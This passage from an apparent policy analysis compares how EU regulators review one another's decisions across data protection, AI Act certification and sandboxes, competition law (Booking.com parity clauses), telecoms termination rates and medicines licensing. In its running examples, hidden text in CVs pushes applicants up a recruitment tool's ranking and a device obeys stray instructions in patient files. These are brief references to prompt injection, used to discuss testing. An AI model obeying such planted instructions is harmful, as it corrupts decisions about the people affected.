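Ireland leads many of the largest cases because Facebook, Apple, Google and Twitter all put their European headquarters there, as Space Daily's *Ireland fines WhatsApp 225 mn euros for breaching EU privacy laws* reported in 2021. Part of the benefit of a headquarters in Ireland is available anywhere in the EU. DeepSeek, which had no establishment in the EU, had to deal with authorities in several countries at once. An office in Paris or Berlin would have spared it that, just as an office in Dublin would have, so forum shopping could explain only why a company preferred Dublin to those cities.

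The case of Facebook's WhatsApp is the best evidence that Ireland was more lenient than other countries. The Irish regulator opened an inquiry on 10 December 2018 into whether WhatsApp explained clearly enough what it did with people's data, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd*. In December 2020 it sent the other authorities a draft decision with a fine of €30–50 million, according to Hunton's *Irish Commissioner Fines WhatsApp €225 Million for GDPR Violations*. Eight authorities objected. In a binding decision of 28 July 2021, the Board told Ireland to reassess and increase the fine, and Ireland raised it to €225 million.

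The fine is still in dispute. In February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* that WhatsApp can challenge the Board's decision directly, and sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the Board was right.

Corrections like this one make a lenient lead authority less valuable. Let D be the difference between the fine that the other authorities would want and the fine that a lenient lead authority proposes, and let c be the chance that the others correct it. The company's expected gain from having the lenient authority is then

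gain = (1 − c) × D

With the WhatsApp figures, D is at least €175 million (225 − 50). If the other authorities never corrected Ireland, a company in WhatsApp's position would save all of that. If they corrected it nine times out of ten, the expected saving would drop to €17.5 million, which might still be worth having but is a poor reason to move a headquarters.

The formula leaves out delay, which may be worth more to a company than a smaller fine. Other authorities can object only once there is a draft decision, and Ireland took two years to produce one. During that time WhatsApp could carry on as before.

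EU lawmakers have tried to fix this with a procedural regulation, adopted in November 2025, that applies from April 2027. It gives the lead authority 15 months to produce a draft decision, plus up to 12 more in complex cases. The lead authority must also send the other authorities an early summary of the main issues, so that they can argue about the scope of an inquiry while it is still under way. The time limits are not very tight, since the inquiry into WhatsApp took about 24 months to reach a draft and would fit within the extended limit of 27. The regulation also doesn't change which authority leads.

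Ireland's defenders reply that the companies were there before the GDPR created lead authorities. Facebook chose Dublin for its international headquarters in 2008, ten years earlier, so it is unlikely to have done so to get a particular regulator. They also point to large later fines, such as the €1.2 billion Ireland imposed on Meta, Facebook's owner, in May 2023, a record at the time. And they say that a decision against a company with excellent lawyers takes years to prepare because it has to withstand a court challenge.

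The timing is a strong argument, at least for the older companies. The Meta fine is a weaker one, since Ireland had proposed no fine and the Board required it to impose one. The need for care in court explains a slow inquiry better than it explains a low fine. So Ireland seems to have been more lenient than several of its counterparts, but its leniency probably didn't bring the companies to Dublin.

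Newer companies, including OpenAI, knew the rule when they chose a country. If other courts follow the Rome ruling on OpenAI's fine, a company under investigation can change its regulator by opening a headquarters during the case. The company could benefit even if the new regulator weren't lenient, because starting again takes time. No public evidence shows that OpenAI chose Ireland for this reason, and an American technology company has many ordinary reasons to open in Dublin.

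### A lenient home authority under the AI Act

The AI Act has no lead authority for high-risk systems. If the recruitment tool's provider is based in Portugal and sells the tool in Poland, Poland's market surveillance authority can test it and take it off the Polish market, even if Portugal's authority disagrees. Moving to a country with a lenient authority therefore gains the provider very little. The same applies to a provider outside the EU, which must appoint a representative in a member state before it sells a high-risk system in the EU. It can choose the country, but that country's authority cannot clear the system for the others.

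Leniency could still spread if other authorities don't act. Poland has the right to test the tool, but if it has two inspectors and 400 systems to look at, it may accept Portugal's verdict without testing. The provider then benefits from a lenient home authority even though no rule makes Portugal's verdict binding. This is a real possibility while so many of the authorities are new. The remedy is to give authorities enough staff to check at least a sample of the systems that other countries have cleared.

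A model maker that preferred national authorities to the AI Office could try to sell its recruitment tool through a subsidiary, but the Omnibus rule on corporate groups keeps that from working. The model maker would have to leave the business to an unrelated firm, which is a lot to give up for a different regulator.

### Choosing a certifier

The choice of notified body matters more, because its certificate is valid in every member state. The manufacturer of the medical device can apply to any notified body designated for that type of device, in any country, and it pays for the assessment. A crypto licence from Malta similarly lets a firm operate across the EU. National authorities can still act against a certified device, but they will presumably spend most of their time on systems that nobody has checked.

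The recruitment tool needs no certificate, so its provider has no certifier to choose. Once harmonised standards exist, providers of biometric systems can also avoid certification by fully applying them. If police or border authorities will use the biometric system, a market surveillance authority does the certifying, so the provider cannot choose its certifier.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet, so there is no record of how AI certifiers differ, but an older case from medical devices is discouraging. In 2012 undercover reporters from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* invented an artificial hip that resembled models already recalled for harming patients. They took it to certifiers in several countries, and one in Slovakia was willing to approve it. The EU has since tightened its device law considerably, so today's certifiers may well be stricter.

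Certifiers don't even have to differ predictably if a manufacturer can keep trying. Take a device that obeys stray instructions in 6% of patient files when the limit is 5%. As with the recruitment tool earlier, a certifier that tests 100 files and allows five failures has a 44% chance of wrongly passing it. If n equally careful certifiers test it independently, the chance that at least one passes it is

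1 − 0.56^n

That is 82% with three certifiers and 94% with five. No certifier in this example is lenient, and the manufacturer needs only permission to apply again, without knowing anything about the certifiers.

The AI Act tries to stop repeated applications. A provider must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, and notified bodies must tell one another about certificates they refuse. These rules are weaker when a provider expects a refusal and withdraws first, because there is then no refusal to report. After a small change to the system, the provider can also argue that its next application is a different one.

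Medical device law is stricter than the AI Act about withdrawn applications for certification. Manufacturers must declare them, and certifiers must inform one another of them. This protects against forum shopping for medical devices, but not for biometric systems that only the AI Act covers. Extending the device rule to all AI certificates would be a small change, and would make sense before the first applications arrive.

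Certifiers must also be independent of the companies they assess. The Commission can investigate a certifier whose competence is in doubt and, if the member state does nothing, suspend or withdraw its designation. These checks can catch a certifier that approves almost anything, but are less likely to catch one that is slightly more lenient than the rest.

### Regulatory sandboxes

The AI Act requires member states to provide regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under an authority's supervision before selling them. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that national authorities may interpret the Act differently in their sandboxes, and that companies may then practise "sandbox arbitrage" by picking the easiest one. Countries have a reason to be accommodating, since a popular sandbox attracts AI firms.

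However, a sandbox can't certify a system or create a legal presumption that it complies. The company gets an exit report that describes the tests and their results. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take the report "positively into account" and speed up their assessment to a reasonable extent, but they can still reach a different conclusion. Luxembourg plans to go slightly further by giving participants an "assurance of compliance", though notified bodies would still issue the certificates.

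Protection from fines is a more valuable benefit. A participant that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the Act for breaches during the test. An authority that reads the rules generously could therefore protect conduct that a stricter one would have stopped. The protection doesn't cover harm that the company causes to others, and data protection and consumer authorities keep their powers. A national authority can halt the testing if it finds a serious risk that the company can't reduce, and it must then inform the AI Office.

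So far, the authorities that run sandboxes have had more choice than the companies that apply to them. Spain opened the first sandbox under the Act, received 44 applications and accepted 12. One of the 12 was a tool that checks job applications against a job's requirements, much like the recruitment tool in the running example. If its provider left with a very favourable report, the Polish authority would have to read it but could still run its own test with hidden text.

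Many companies may not want a place in a regulatory sandbox. They would have to show regulators their trade secrets and perhaps their mistakes, and large firms can pay for private testing instead. Ahern expects harmonised standards to be more attractive because following them, unlike joining a sandbox, creates a presumption of compliance.

The Act requires the Commission to set common rules so that participation in a sandbox is recognised in the same way and has the same legal effects throughout the EU. Equal recognition removes the reason to shop around if every sandbox applies the same tests. But if sandboxes keep their own tests, it makes the easiest one more attractive, because its report counts as much across the EU as a report from the strictest.

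### What would count as proof

Companies clustering at one certifier is only weak evidence that the certifier is lenient. If 60% of AI medical device makers went to the same one, it might be lenient, or it might have the most AI specialists, the shortest queue or staff who speak English. A high pass rate is ambiguous too, because a certifier with a good reputation may attract better devices.

An independent laboratory could distinguish between these explanations. Suppose certifier A refuses 2% of applications and certifier B refuses 12%, and the laboratory tests 200 devices certified by each. If it finds serious faults in 18 of A's devices (9%) and six of B's (3%), a gap that chance would rarely produce, then A's low refusal rate is not simply due to better customers, and A is letting through devices that B would probably stop.

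This would show that A is lenient, but not that manufacturers chose it for that reason. To show that, investigators would need evidence that companies responded to the difference. Manufacturers that withdrew from B might apply to A with the same device. Or, after B announces that it will start testing for hidden instructions, makers of devices that read free text might leave for A while makers of devices that read only X-rays stay. If both groups left, a price rise or a longer queue at B would be a more likely cause. An internal email recommending A because it doesn't run the test would settle the question, but outsiders seldom see such emails.

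Medicines companies have had this kind of choice for decades, but evidence on how they use it is still missing. Ebbers and colleagues suggest that companies may withdraw an application after objections and file it again in other countries, sometimes with different claims. Public records leave out applications that companies withdraw early, so the researchers had to ask the companies. Only 16 of the 58 they approached replied, and the association of generics makers, whose members file most of the applications, declined to take part. The companies that replied had withdrawn 14 of 208 applications in every country before any formal dispute. The survey doesn't establish how many of the 14 were filed again elsewhere.

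## Reviewing national decisions before they take effect: competition and telecoms

A lenient or eccentric decision does less damage if someone else reviews it before it takes effect. In two fields of EU law, national authorities must send certain draft decisions to the European Commission before adopting them. Competition authorities must wait 30 days, and if the Commission objects to a draft, its only formal power is to take over the whole case. Telecoms regulators must wait at least a month, and the Commission can veto some of their drafts. Both systems have run for more than twenty years, so there is enough experience to see which disagreements they prevent and which they don't.

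### How competition authorities warn one another

EU competition law rests on two articles of the EU's founding treaties. Article 101 bans agreements between companies that restrict competition, such as price-fixing, unless the benefits are large enough to justify them. Article 102 bans a dominant company from abusing its position. *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (Council of the European Union, 2002) has let national authorities apply both articles in full since 1 May 2004. If a case could affect trade between member states, an authority that uses its national competition law must apply the EU articles too. National law can be stricter than EU law on what a company does alone, but not on agreements.

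The national authorities and the Commission form the European Competition Network, which handles a case in four steps:

1. The authority tells the Commission about a new case before, or just after, its first formal investigative measure. The other authorities can see this notice.
2. If several authorities are interested, they settle who will act, normally within two months.
3. At least 30 days before it adopts its decision, the authority sends the Commission a summary of the case and the draft. EU Monitor reproduces the wording, which covers decisions that order a company to end a breach, accept a company's commitments, or withdraw a block exemption (a general permission for a type of agreement).
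4. The Commission can comment informally, or it can open its own proceedings. If it does, the national authority loses the case.

The European Commission's *Commission Notice on cooperation within the Network of Competition Authorities* (2004) lists when the Commission would normally take a case away from a national authority. It would do so, for example, when authorities plan conflicting decisions in the same case, when a draft decision obviously conflicts with settled case law, or when an authority drags out its proceedings. The Commission must consult the national authority first.

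The Commission has hardly ever used this power. According to its report on the first five years, it received more than 300 draft decisions and took over none of the cases to keep the law consistent. Either the drafts were consistent, or informal comments fixed them, or the Commission tolerated the differences because taking over a case means investigating it itself.

The authorities prefer the first two explanations. In the European Commission's *Summary report of NCA feedback on the evaluation of Regulations 1/2003* (2024), which draws on answers from 25 authorities, they credited the shared rules and the advance notices with keeping decisions consistent. They also valued talking to the Commission before a draft existed, and thought the option of formally consulting it on a case was perhaps underused. The authorities were assessing their own network, so their praise is weak evidence.

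Lawyers who defend companies have less reason to judge the system favourably. The *Support Study for the Evaluation of Regulations 1/2003 and 773/2004* (Steppe, Devroe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 193 outside and in-house lawyers on how well the authorities divide up cases and cooperate. About 53% were positive, 16% lukewarm and 31% negative. More than a third complained that they could not tell why a case had gone to one authority rather than another. Six said it was unclear how the Commission deals with the notices and drafts it receives.

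Only about 9% of the lawyers, some 17 people, complained about inconsistent decisions, and all of their examples concerned a single type of contract clause, the "most favoured nation" or price-parity clause. Steppe and colleagues count at least 1,330 decisions by national authorities between 2004 and 2022, and the Austrian Federal Competition Authority counts more than 1,700 up to the end of 2023. One notorious split in so many decisions is a good record. But lawyers mostly know about published decisions, and cases that end without a decision can escape the network's notice.

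### Why no national authority can clear a company

The drafts listed in step 3 don't include decisions to take no action. If Poland's competition authority investigates a company and drops the case, it sends no draft. Since 2021, however, it has had to tell the Commission when it closes a case it had reported.

A national competition authority can't close a case by ruling that the company has not broken EU law. The Polish authority had investigated Telekomunikacja Polska, the former telephone monopoly, for abusing its dominant position, and found no abuse. A competitor, Tele2 Polska, challenged the outcome, and the Polish courts asked the Court of Justice whether the authority could have made such a ruling under EU law. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-375/09* (2011), known as Tele2 Polska, held that only the Commission can find that there has been no abuse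 under EU law. A national authority that lacks proof can decide only that it has no grounds for action.

The Court was concerned with uniformity. If a national authority's finding of no infringement had legal effect, it could stop the Commission from later finding the same conduct illegal, and the most lenient of 27 authorities could settle the law for everyone.

Critics of the ruling had two worries. Mondaq's *EU antitrust proceedings and national competition authorities* points out that a "no grounds for action" decision doesn't address the merits and binds nobody, so the Commission or another national authority can investigate the same conduct again. A company that has spent years defending itself therefore gets very little certainty. Petit (2011), in *The perverse effects of the Court's ruling in Tele2 Polska*, suggested that officials with a weak case, who could not close it with a finding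 of innocence, might seek commitments instead. The company would promise to change something, and the authority would make the promise binding without having to prove much.

The lack of certainty is a drawback, but probably an acceptable one, because it makes forum shopping pointless when a clearance is worthless elsewhere. Petit's worry is harder to dismiss. A commitment decision finds neither a breach nor that the remaining conduct is lawful, so one authority can accept a practice that another rejects without formally contradicting it, as happened with hotel bookings.

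### Booking.com and the price of a hotel room

Booking.com lists hotel rooms and takes a commission on each booking. Suppose a room costs €100 on the site and the commission is €15. The hotel keeps €85. If it sold the same room on its own website for €90, the guest would save €10 and the hotel would earn €5 more. Price-parity clauses in Booking.com's contracts prevented this. They came in two forms:

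- A wide clause forbids the hotel to offer a lower price anywhere, including on rival booking sites.
- A narrow clause lets the hotel charge less on rival sites, but not on its own website.

Booking.com defended the clauses as protection against free-riding. Guests could find and compare hotels on its site and then book directly at a lower price, so Booking.com would bear the costs of the search without earning anything from the booking.

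Several national authorities investigated at about the same time, in regular contact with one another and with the Commission. In April 2015 the French, Italian and Swedish authorities accepted the same commitment from Booking.com to give up its wide clauses and keep narrow ones. Booking.com then applied the change across Europe from July. The authorities had coordinated very well, but their common approach lasted only eight months.

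In December 2015 the German authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited the narrow clauses as well. It argued that they still stopped hotels from competing through their own websites. They also weakened competition between booking sites, because a hotel that cut its price on a rival site would undercut its own website, which few hotels want to do.

| Date | Who decided | Verdict on narrow clauses |
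|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | French, Italian and Swedish competition authorities | Accepted, in exchange for dropping wide clauses |
| August 2015 | French parliament | Banned |
| December 2015 | German competition authority | Banned |
| August 2017 | Italian parliament | Banned |
| June 2019 | Appeal court in Düsseldorf | Allowed |
| May 2021 | German Federal Court of Justice | Banned |
| September 2024 | Court of Justice of the EU | Not exempt from the ban on restrictive agreements as "ancillary" clauses |

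Within four months, the French parliament overturned its competition authority's compromise. The two German courts disagreed about free-riding on the same case file. The Düsseldorf court considered narrow clauses a fair protection against disloyal hotels, while the Federal Court of Justice thought the problem was small, partly because Booking.com had kept growing in Germany after dropping the clauses.

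Ten national authorities and the Commission then measured the results. They collected price data, surveyed about 16,000 hotels, and published the findings in April 2017. Germany had no clauses and most other countries had narrow ones, which allowed the two approaches to be compared. The network concluded that the changes had generally improved competition. But about four in five hotels that answered were still not charging different prices on different booking sites, and nearly half did not know that Booking.com and its rival Expedia had changed or dropped their clauses. Some nine in ten saw no change in the basic commission. Because so many hotels were unaware of the changes, it was hard to tell from the survey whether the rules worked, and the study did not settle whether Germany or the other countries had chosen better. The authorities decided to keep watching the market.

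The Court of Justice came closer to an answer on 19 September 2024, in a case between Booking.com and a group of German hotels. Booking.com had argued that Article 101's ban did not apply to its clauses because they were "ancillary", meaning that the booking service could not work without them. The Court held that neither wide nor narrow clauses qualify, since nobody had shown that the platform would not be viable without them. The ruling did not declare the clauses illegal. An authority must still show that they restrict competition, and a company can still try to justify them.

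By then the question mattered much less. Nine years after the split began, legislators had ended it with the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for the largest platforms. The Act bans "gatekeepers" from using either kind of clause, and the Commission had designated Booking.com as one.

### Why 30 days' notice did not prevent the split

The Booking.com dispute fails the test of swapping files. The German authority knew what its colleagues had accepted in April and still prohibited the clause. Market conditions varied between countries, and the 25 authorities surveyed by the European Commission warned that such variation can lead to slightly different assessments of similar conduct. But the contracts and the free-riding argument were almost identical, and the authorities weighed the same considerations and reached different conclusions.

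The Commission had been involved throughout and had the information it needed, but it had no proportionate way to respond. It could send comments, which the Bundeskartellamt was free to reject, or it could take over the German case. Taking over would have meant investigating a market where the Commission had just helped three authorities reach a compromise, and probably telling Germany that it was being too strict, with no Court of Justice ruling to rely on. The Commission did neither publicly, and it never opened its own case on the clauses.

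The timing made review harder, because an authority sends its draft near the end of an investigation that may have taken years, when its officials have already met the companies, written a few hundred pages and become convinced of their case. Thirty days is enough to correct a misreading of case law, but few authorities will give up a theory of harm in that time. Several of the 25 authorities asked to coordinate before anyone takes a first measure, though the Booking.com case suggests that even this can fail when officials disagree about substance.

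The German ban did not formally contradict the French, Italian and Swedish decisions, because those authorities had not declared the narrow clause lawful and, after Tele2 Polska, could not have done so. In practice, though, Germany banned a clause that the other three had let stand.

The notice system also gives the Commission no control over parliaments and little over courts. The Commission can submit written observations to a national court, but the authorities found it reluctant to do so. They also reported that the system for sending national judgments to the Commission was not working as intended. Of the seven verdicts in the table above, only the two by competition authorities went through the network.

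### How telecoms regulators submit their drafts

Telecoms regulators decide in advance which companies need special rules. A former monopoly that owns the only cable into most homes may have to rent it to rivals at a regulated price. The regulator first defines a market, such as wholesale access to fixed lines. It then assesses whether any company has "significant market power" in that market and chooses the obligations, called remedies, that the company must meet.

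Regulators still call the review of these decisions the Article 7 procedure, after its place in an older directive. Its rules are now in Articles 32 and 33 of the European Electronic Communications Code, adopted in 2018. The procedure works like this:

1. The regulator consults the public in its own country, normally for at least 30 days.
2. It sends the draft and its reasons to the Commission, to the other countries' regulators and to BEREC, the Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications, in which the national regulators sit together. All of them have one month to comment.
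3. If the Commission has no serious doubts, the regulator takes "utmost account" of any comments and can adopt the measure.
4. If the Commission has serious doubts about the market definition or the finding on market power, the regulator must wait another two months. BEREC publishes an opinion within the first six weeks, saying whether the regulator should keep, change or withdraw the draft.
5. By the end of the two months, the Commission either drops its doubts or vetoes the draft. After a veto, the regulator has six months to withdraw or amend it, and an amended draft goes through the procedure again.

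The Commission has less power over remedies. If it doubts a remedy, the regulator must wait three months while it discusses the draft with the Commission and BEREC, which again gives its opinion within six weeks. In the month after the three-month wait, the Commission can recommend that the regulator change or withdraw the remedy. The regulator can refuse if it explains why. The Commission can veto a remedy only if BEREC shares its doubts, and only in two narrow situations: certain access duties for companies without market power, and some deals in which companies invest in a network together.

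The telecoms review differs from the competition network in three ways. The Commission can object to one step of a regulator's reasoning without having to take over the regulator's work. It assesses decisions against a published recommendation that lists the markets likely to need regulation, of which there were 18 in 2003 and two in the current version, from 2020. The review also covers decisions that a company does not have market power, the telecoms equivalent of a clearance.

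In 2004 the Commission vetoed a Finnish finding that no company had market power in some markets for international calls. A few months later it vetoed a Finnish finding that one company had market power in mobile access. In both cases it thought the evidence was too weak.

Vetoes have been rare. By March 2010, when the Commission vetoed a Polish measure on internet traffic, its consecutive case numbers showed that it had received more than 1,000 drafts in seven years. It had vetoed only a handful, from Finland, Austria, Germany and Poland, or well under 1%. This rate understates the Commission's influence, because regulators can withdraw a draft if they expect a veto, and may avoid writing such drafts after reading earlier vetoes.

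### The price of connecting a call

When a customer of one mobile network calls a customer of another, the caller's network pays the other a per-minute fee, called the termination rate, for connecting the call. Networks don't compete over this fee, because only one network can connect calls to a given number. The person who receives the call chose that network but doesn't pay the fee, so they have no reason to care how high it is.

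In 2005 the German regulator concluded in a draft decision that Deutsche Telekom's smaller rivals did not have market power over calls to their own customers, because Deutsche Telekom was a big enough buyer to limit their prices. The Commission settled the dispute by vetoing the draft, because in its view each network, however small, controls the only way to reach its customers.

The next dispute was about the price, which is a remedy. In 2009 the Commission recommended that all regulators calculate termination rates from the costs a network would save if it stopped connecting other networks' calls:

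rate = (cost of all services − cost of all services except incoming calls) / incoming minutes

Suppose a network costs €500 million a year to run, would cost €480 million without incoming calls from other networks, and handles 4 billion minutes of those calls a year. The recommended rate is the €20 million difference divided by 4 billion minutes, or 0.5 cents a minute. Some regulators wanted the rate to also cover a share of general costs, such as head offices and radio masts that the network would need anyway. If that share is €40 million, the rate rises to 1.5 cents. Both are respectable ways to calculate a cost, but the second gives a rate three times as high.

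Germany chose the broader method and set mobile rates at 1.85 cents a minute from December 2012 and 1.79 cents a year later. France used the recommended method, and its rate was 0.8 cents. If each country's customers made 100 million minutes of calls to the other's mobile phones, German networks would collect €1.79 million and French networks €0.8 million, so French callers would in effect subsidise German networks by about €1 million.

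The Commission raised serious doubts, and BEREC, made up of the German regulator's peers, shared them. In 2013 the Commission recommended that Germany change its rates. The regulator was entitled to keep them and did so. It switched to the recommended method only at the end of 2016, when the rate fell to 1.1 cents.

The Dutch regulator agreed with the Commission and wanted to use its recommended method, but the Dutch court that hears telecoms appeals ruled that the regulator had to allow the higher rates. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that a national court may depart from the Commission's recommendation only if the facts of the case, especially the features of the national market, require it. As with Booking.com, careful review of the regulator's draft had no effect on the judges who ruled later.

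Legislators again settled the dispute, after more than a decade of drafts, doubts, opinions and recommendations. The Code required the Commission to set a single maximum rate for the whole EU. The Commission did so in a short regulation that took effect in July 2021 and lowered the cap for mobile calls in steps to 0.2 cents by 2024.

### Which disagreements each review catches

The two German termination cases are close to a controlled comparison, because the Commission was reviewing the same regulator on the same service and was confident both times. It prevailed at once in the case where it had a veto, but waited more than three years in the one where it could only recommend. The comparison is imperfect because the 2005 question had a clearer answer than how to share the cost of a radio mast. Still, persuasion seems to work well on regulators who are unsure or mistaken, but badly on those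 who have thought about the matter and disagree.

| | Competition | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the draft | The Commission, which can share it | The Commission, BEREC and all other regulators |
| Wait if nobody objects | 30 days | One month |
| What the Commission can do | Comment, or take over the whole case | Veto findings on markets and market power; recommend on most remedies |
| Opinion from other national authorities | No regular one | Yes, published, within six weeks |
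| Review of decisions in the company's favour | No | Yes |
| Best-known failure | Booking.com | Mobile termination rates |

BEREC's published opinion deserves more credit than it gets. A national regulator finds it harder to dismiss the Commission as a distant body that wants more power when regulators in other countries agree with the Commission. If they side with the national regulator instead, the Commission has to explain publicly why its judgment is better than theirs. The competition network has an advisory committee of national authorities, but its regular task is to comment on the Commission's drafts. It can only discuss national drafts, not issue opinions on them.

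In both systems, review before adoption can correct a bad decision but not a failure to act. A competition authority that ignores complaints about hotel clauses has no draft to send, and neither does a telecoms regulator that puts off its market analysis, though the Code sets deadlines for that analysis.

Review takes longest when authorities disagree:

| Telecoms draft | Longest wait before the regulator can act |
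|---|---|
| No serious doubts | 1 month |
| Doubts about market power, later dropped | 3 months |
| Doubts about a remedy, then a recommendation | 5 months |
| Veto, full six months to amend, new notification without doubts | 10 months |

The average is much lower, because most drafts raise no doubts. If the Commission questioned market power in one draft in twenty and later dropped its doubts, and let the others pass, the average wait would be

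0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.1 months

The wait is a small burden for a market analysis that will stay in force for up to five years, and for competition decisions, which usually follow years of investigation. Some authorities did tell the European Commission that 30 days felt rather long for simple settlements. Both systems let an authority act quickly in an emergency. The duty to send a draft 30 days ahead does not cover interim measures in competition cases, and a telecoms regulator can adopt an urgent provisional measure at once and notify it afterwards.

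### Two reforms in opposite moods

The Commission is revising both systems, though it has moved cautiously on competition. The European Commission (2025) opened a call for evidence on Regulation 1/2003 in July 2025, saying it wanted to keep enforcement effective and uniform while reducing the burden on companies and on itself. It held a workshop with interested parties that December, according to its *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* page. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025), citing a Commission presentation, reported that the proposal was due in the third quarter of 2026 and that member states would agree on it from 2027. The European Parliament only gives an opinion on this kind of law.

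In February 2026, Teresa Ribera, the commissioner for competition, described the main choice the Commission was weighing (Eunews, 2026). It could harmonise the rules on what companies do alone, where national law can still be stricter, or expand coordination and information exchange within the network. Harmonisation would remove a legal source of divergence, but it would not have helped with Booking.com, where the dispute was about agreements and the authorities already shared the rules. More coordination might have helped a little, but those authorities were already coordinating. A milder power than taking over the case would address the problem more directly. The Commission could, for example, publish its objection to a draft decision and require a reasoned reply, as it does in telecoms.

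A few of the lawyers Steppe and colleagues interviewed wanted a formal timetable showing when the Commission can intervene. Others wanted companies under investigation to have the right to ask it to intervene. Such a right would produce many requests from companies that were simply losing their cases, but it would at least reveal disagreements between national authorities.

The Commission wants more power over telecoms through the Digital Networks Act, which it proposed on 21 January 2026 to replace much of the current framework. The Parliament and the member states now have to agree on a text. BEREC's *SMP Remedies (incl. Harmonised Access Products) of the DNA* (2026) explains that the draft would extend the Commission's veto to most remedies. The exceptions are access to passive networks, such as ducts and poles, and access products that the EU has already harmonised. Under such a rule,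 the Commission could probably have stopped Germany's termination rates in 2013.

BEREC objects to centralising the choice of remedies. It does not see how this would simplify anything, since the veto needs a procedure with several stages, and it criticises the draft's legal standards as vague. BEREC also made an early assessment of the wider proposal in March 2026, and warned in its press release that the bigger veto and other changes could leave regulators less able to deal with national market needs.

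BEREC's members would lose power under the proposal, so their opposition is unsurprising, but their point about standards is a good one. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications published early assessment*, the draft would also end the Commission's duty to publish its list of relevant markets. The Commission's vetoes have been predictable largely because that list was public. A wider veto without a published list might still make national decisions more alike, but regulators would learn what the Commission wants only by having drafts rejected.

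Another argument for leaving remedies to national regulators is that they know local conditions, such as whether the existing ducts are suitable for sharing. When the Commission proposed the Code in 2016, it asked for a wider veto over remedies, but legislators gave it only two narrow vetoes, both of which need BEREC's agreement. Extending the veto to all remedies, still subject to BEREC's agreement, would be a reasonable compromise. The Commission could then block an outlier but could not overrule a choice that most regulators would also have made.

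### Drafts under the AI Act

The AI Act has no general requirement that national authorities submit draft decisions for review. Poland's market surveillance authority can restrict the recruitment tool without first sending anyone a draft. Other countries and the Commission can object afterwards, and a separate procedure then settles the matter.

The Act does contain something close to an early warning. An authority that finds a risky system in breach normally gives the company at most 15 working days to fix it. If the problem probably extends beyond its borders, the authority must tell the Commission and the other member states what it found and what it has demanded. Portugal would therefore hear about hidden text in CVs roughly three weeks before a Polish restriction. Nobody has to reply, but Portugal could use the time to test the same version, or tell Poland that it has already tested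 the tool and found no problem. This would require nothing beyond the Act's existing obligations, provided that the notice names the version and includes the test method.

The Act also requires certifiers, called notified bodies, to be checked in advance. A member state that designates one must notify the Commission and the other member states, and the body can start work only if none of them objects within two weeks, or two months if it lacks an accreditation certificate. Lawmakers evidently accepted this delay, presumably because a certifier's decisions apply in every member state. Once the body is operating, however, its certificates can take effect without outside review.

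The competition network's 30-day wait would be too long for dangerous AI systems. Suppose the recruitment tool reads 2,000 applications a day in Poland, and 1% of them contain hidden text that moves the applicant up the list. Over 30 days, 600 applicants would move up this way. With a medical device, people could die during the delay. An AI authority needs to be able to act without waiting in urgent cases, as competition and telecoms authorities can.

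Prior review makes more sense for decisions that nobody needs urgently. Suppose an authority plans to accept that a CV-summarising tool is exempt from the high-risk rules. If the tool is already on sale, a delay of two or three weeks harms no one, and the decision will influence how other providers describe their products. Telecoms regulators already submit similar decisions for review when they find that a company needs no special rules. AI authorities could send the AI Board a short draft, receive a published opinion from their peers, and remain free to disagree if they give reasons. This may require no new powers, since the Board can already give opinions on how to apply the Act.

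Such a review would need a standard, and the Commission's guidelines on high-risk uses are the obvious one. It would also have to be selective, because the 27 countries might classify thousands of systems a year and the Board couldn't review that many drafts properly. Authorities could send only drafts on types of system that the guidelines don't cover, or on systems that another authority has already judged differently. The second group would be hard to identify, because an authority can't know that its draft conflicts with another authority's decision unless that decision is recorded somewhere it can search.

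## Settling disagreements with a binding decision: medicines and the AI Act

Germany kept its high telephone charges for more than three years because the Commission could only recommend a change. Medicines regulators can't hold out like that, because when they disagree about licensing a medicine, a fixed procedure ends in a decision that binds all of them. The AI Act has a similar procedure, but authorities can use it only to challenge another country's ban on an AI system, not its decision to leave one on sale.

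### One assessment, several licences

Suppose a Dutch company wants to sell its copy of a blood pressure pill in the Netherlands, Poland and Portugal. Each country issues its own licence, but the Dutch agency does the assessment as lead country. The company can take one of two routes:

- **Mutual recognition** applies if the pill already has a licence in one of the countries. The Dutch agency sends the others its assessment report and the approved product information, and they have 90 days to recognise the licence.
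- **The decentralised procedure**, which the EU introduced in 2004, applies if no country has licensed the pill yet. The company applies in all three countries at once, and the Polish and Portuguese agencies see the Dutch assessment before anyone has issued a licence.

On either route, Poland and Portugal can refuse only if they see a "potential serious risk to public health", which EU law defines as a significant probability that a serious hazard from the medicine will affect public health. A Polish assessor who wants one more study but sees no such risk has to accept the Dutch conclusion.

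If Poland objects and can't settle the matter with the Dutch agency, the dispute goes to a coordination group of the national agencies, which has 60 days to reach a consensus. If the group fails, the European Medicines Agency's committee for human medicines takes over. Its members come from every EU country, and they vote if they can't agree (Chatzopoulou, Leiva Eriksson and Eriksson, 2020, *Improving Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Authority*). The Commission then issues a decision that binds all the countries involved, including the lead country, so the Netherlands could have to withdraw a licence it had already granted.

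### A sleeping pill in 2025

A recent dispute shows the whole procedure. Fairmed Healthcare applied in Germany, Austria, Denmark and Sweden for a licence for Melatomed, a copy of Circadin. Circadin is a sleeping pill that releases the hormone melatonin over several hours. The maker of a copy has to show that the body absorbs it at the same rate and to the same extent as the original. Fairmed measured absorption on an empty stomach and after a meal, in about the first three hours and in the hours after that. According to EMA's *Melatomed and associated names*, every result was within the accepted range except absorption in the later hours when the pill was taken after a meal.

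Sweden objected because of that result. Germany, the lead country, referred the dispute to EMA on 7 October 2025. The committee decided on 11 December that the data as a whole were good enough. The Commission issued its binding decision on 18 February 2026, a little over four months after the referral.

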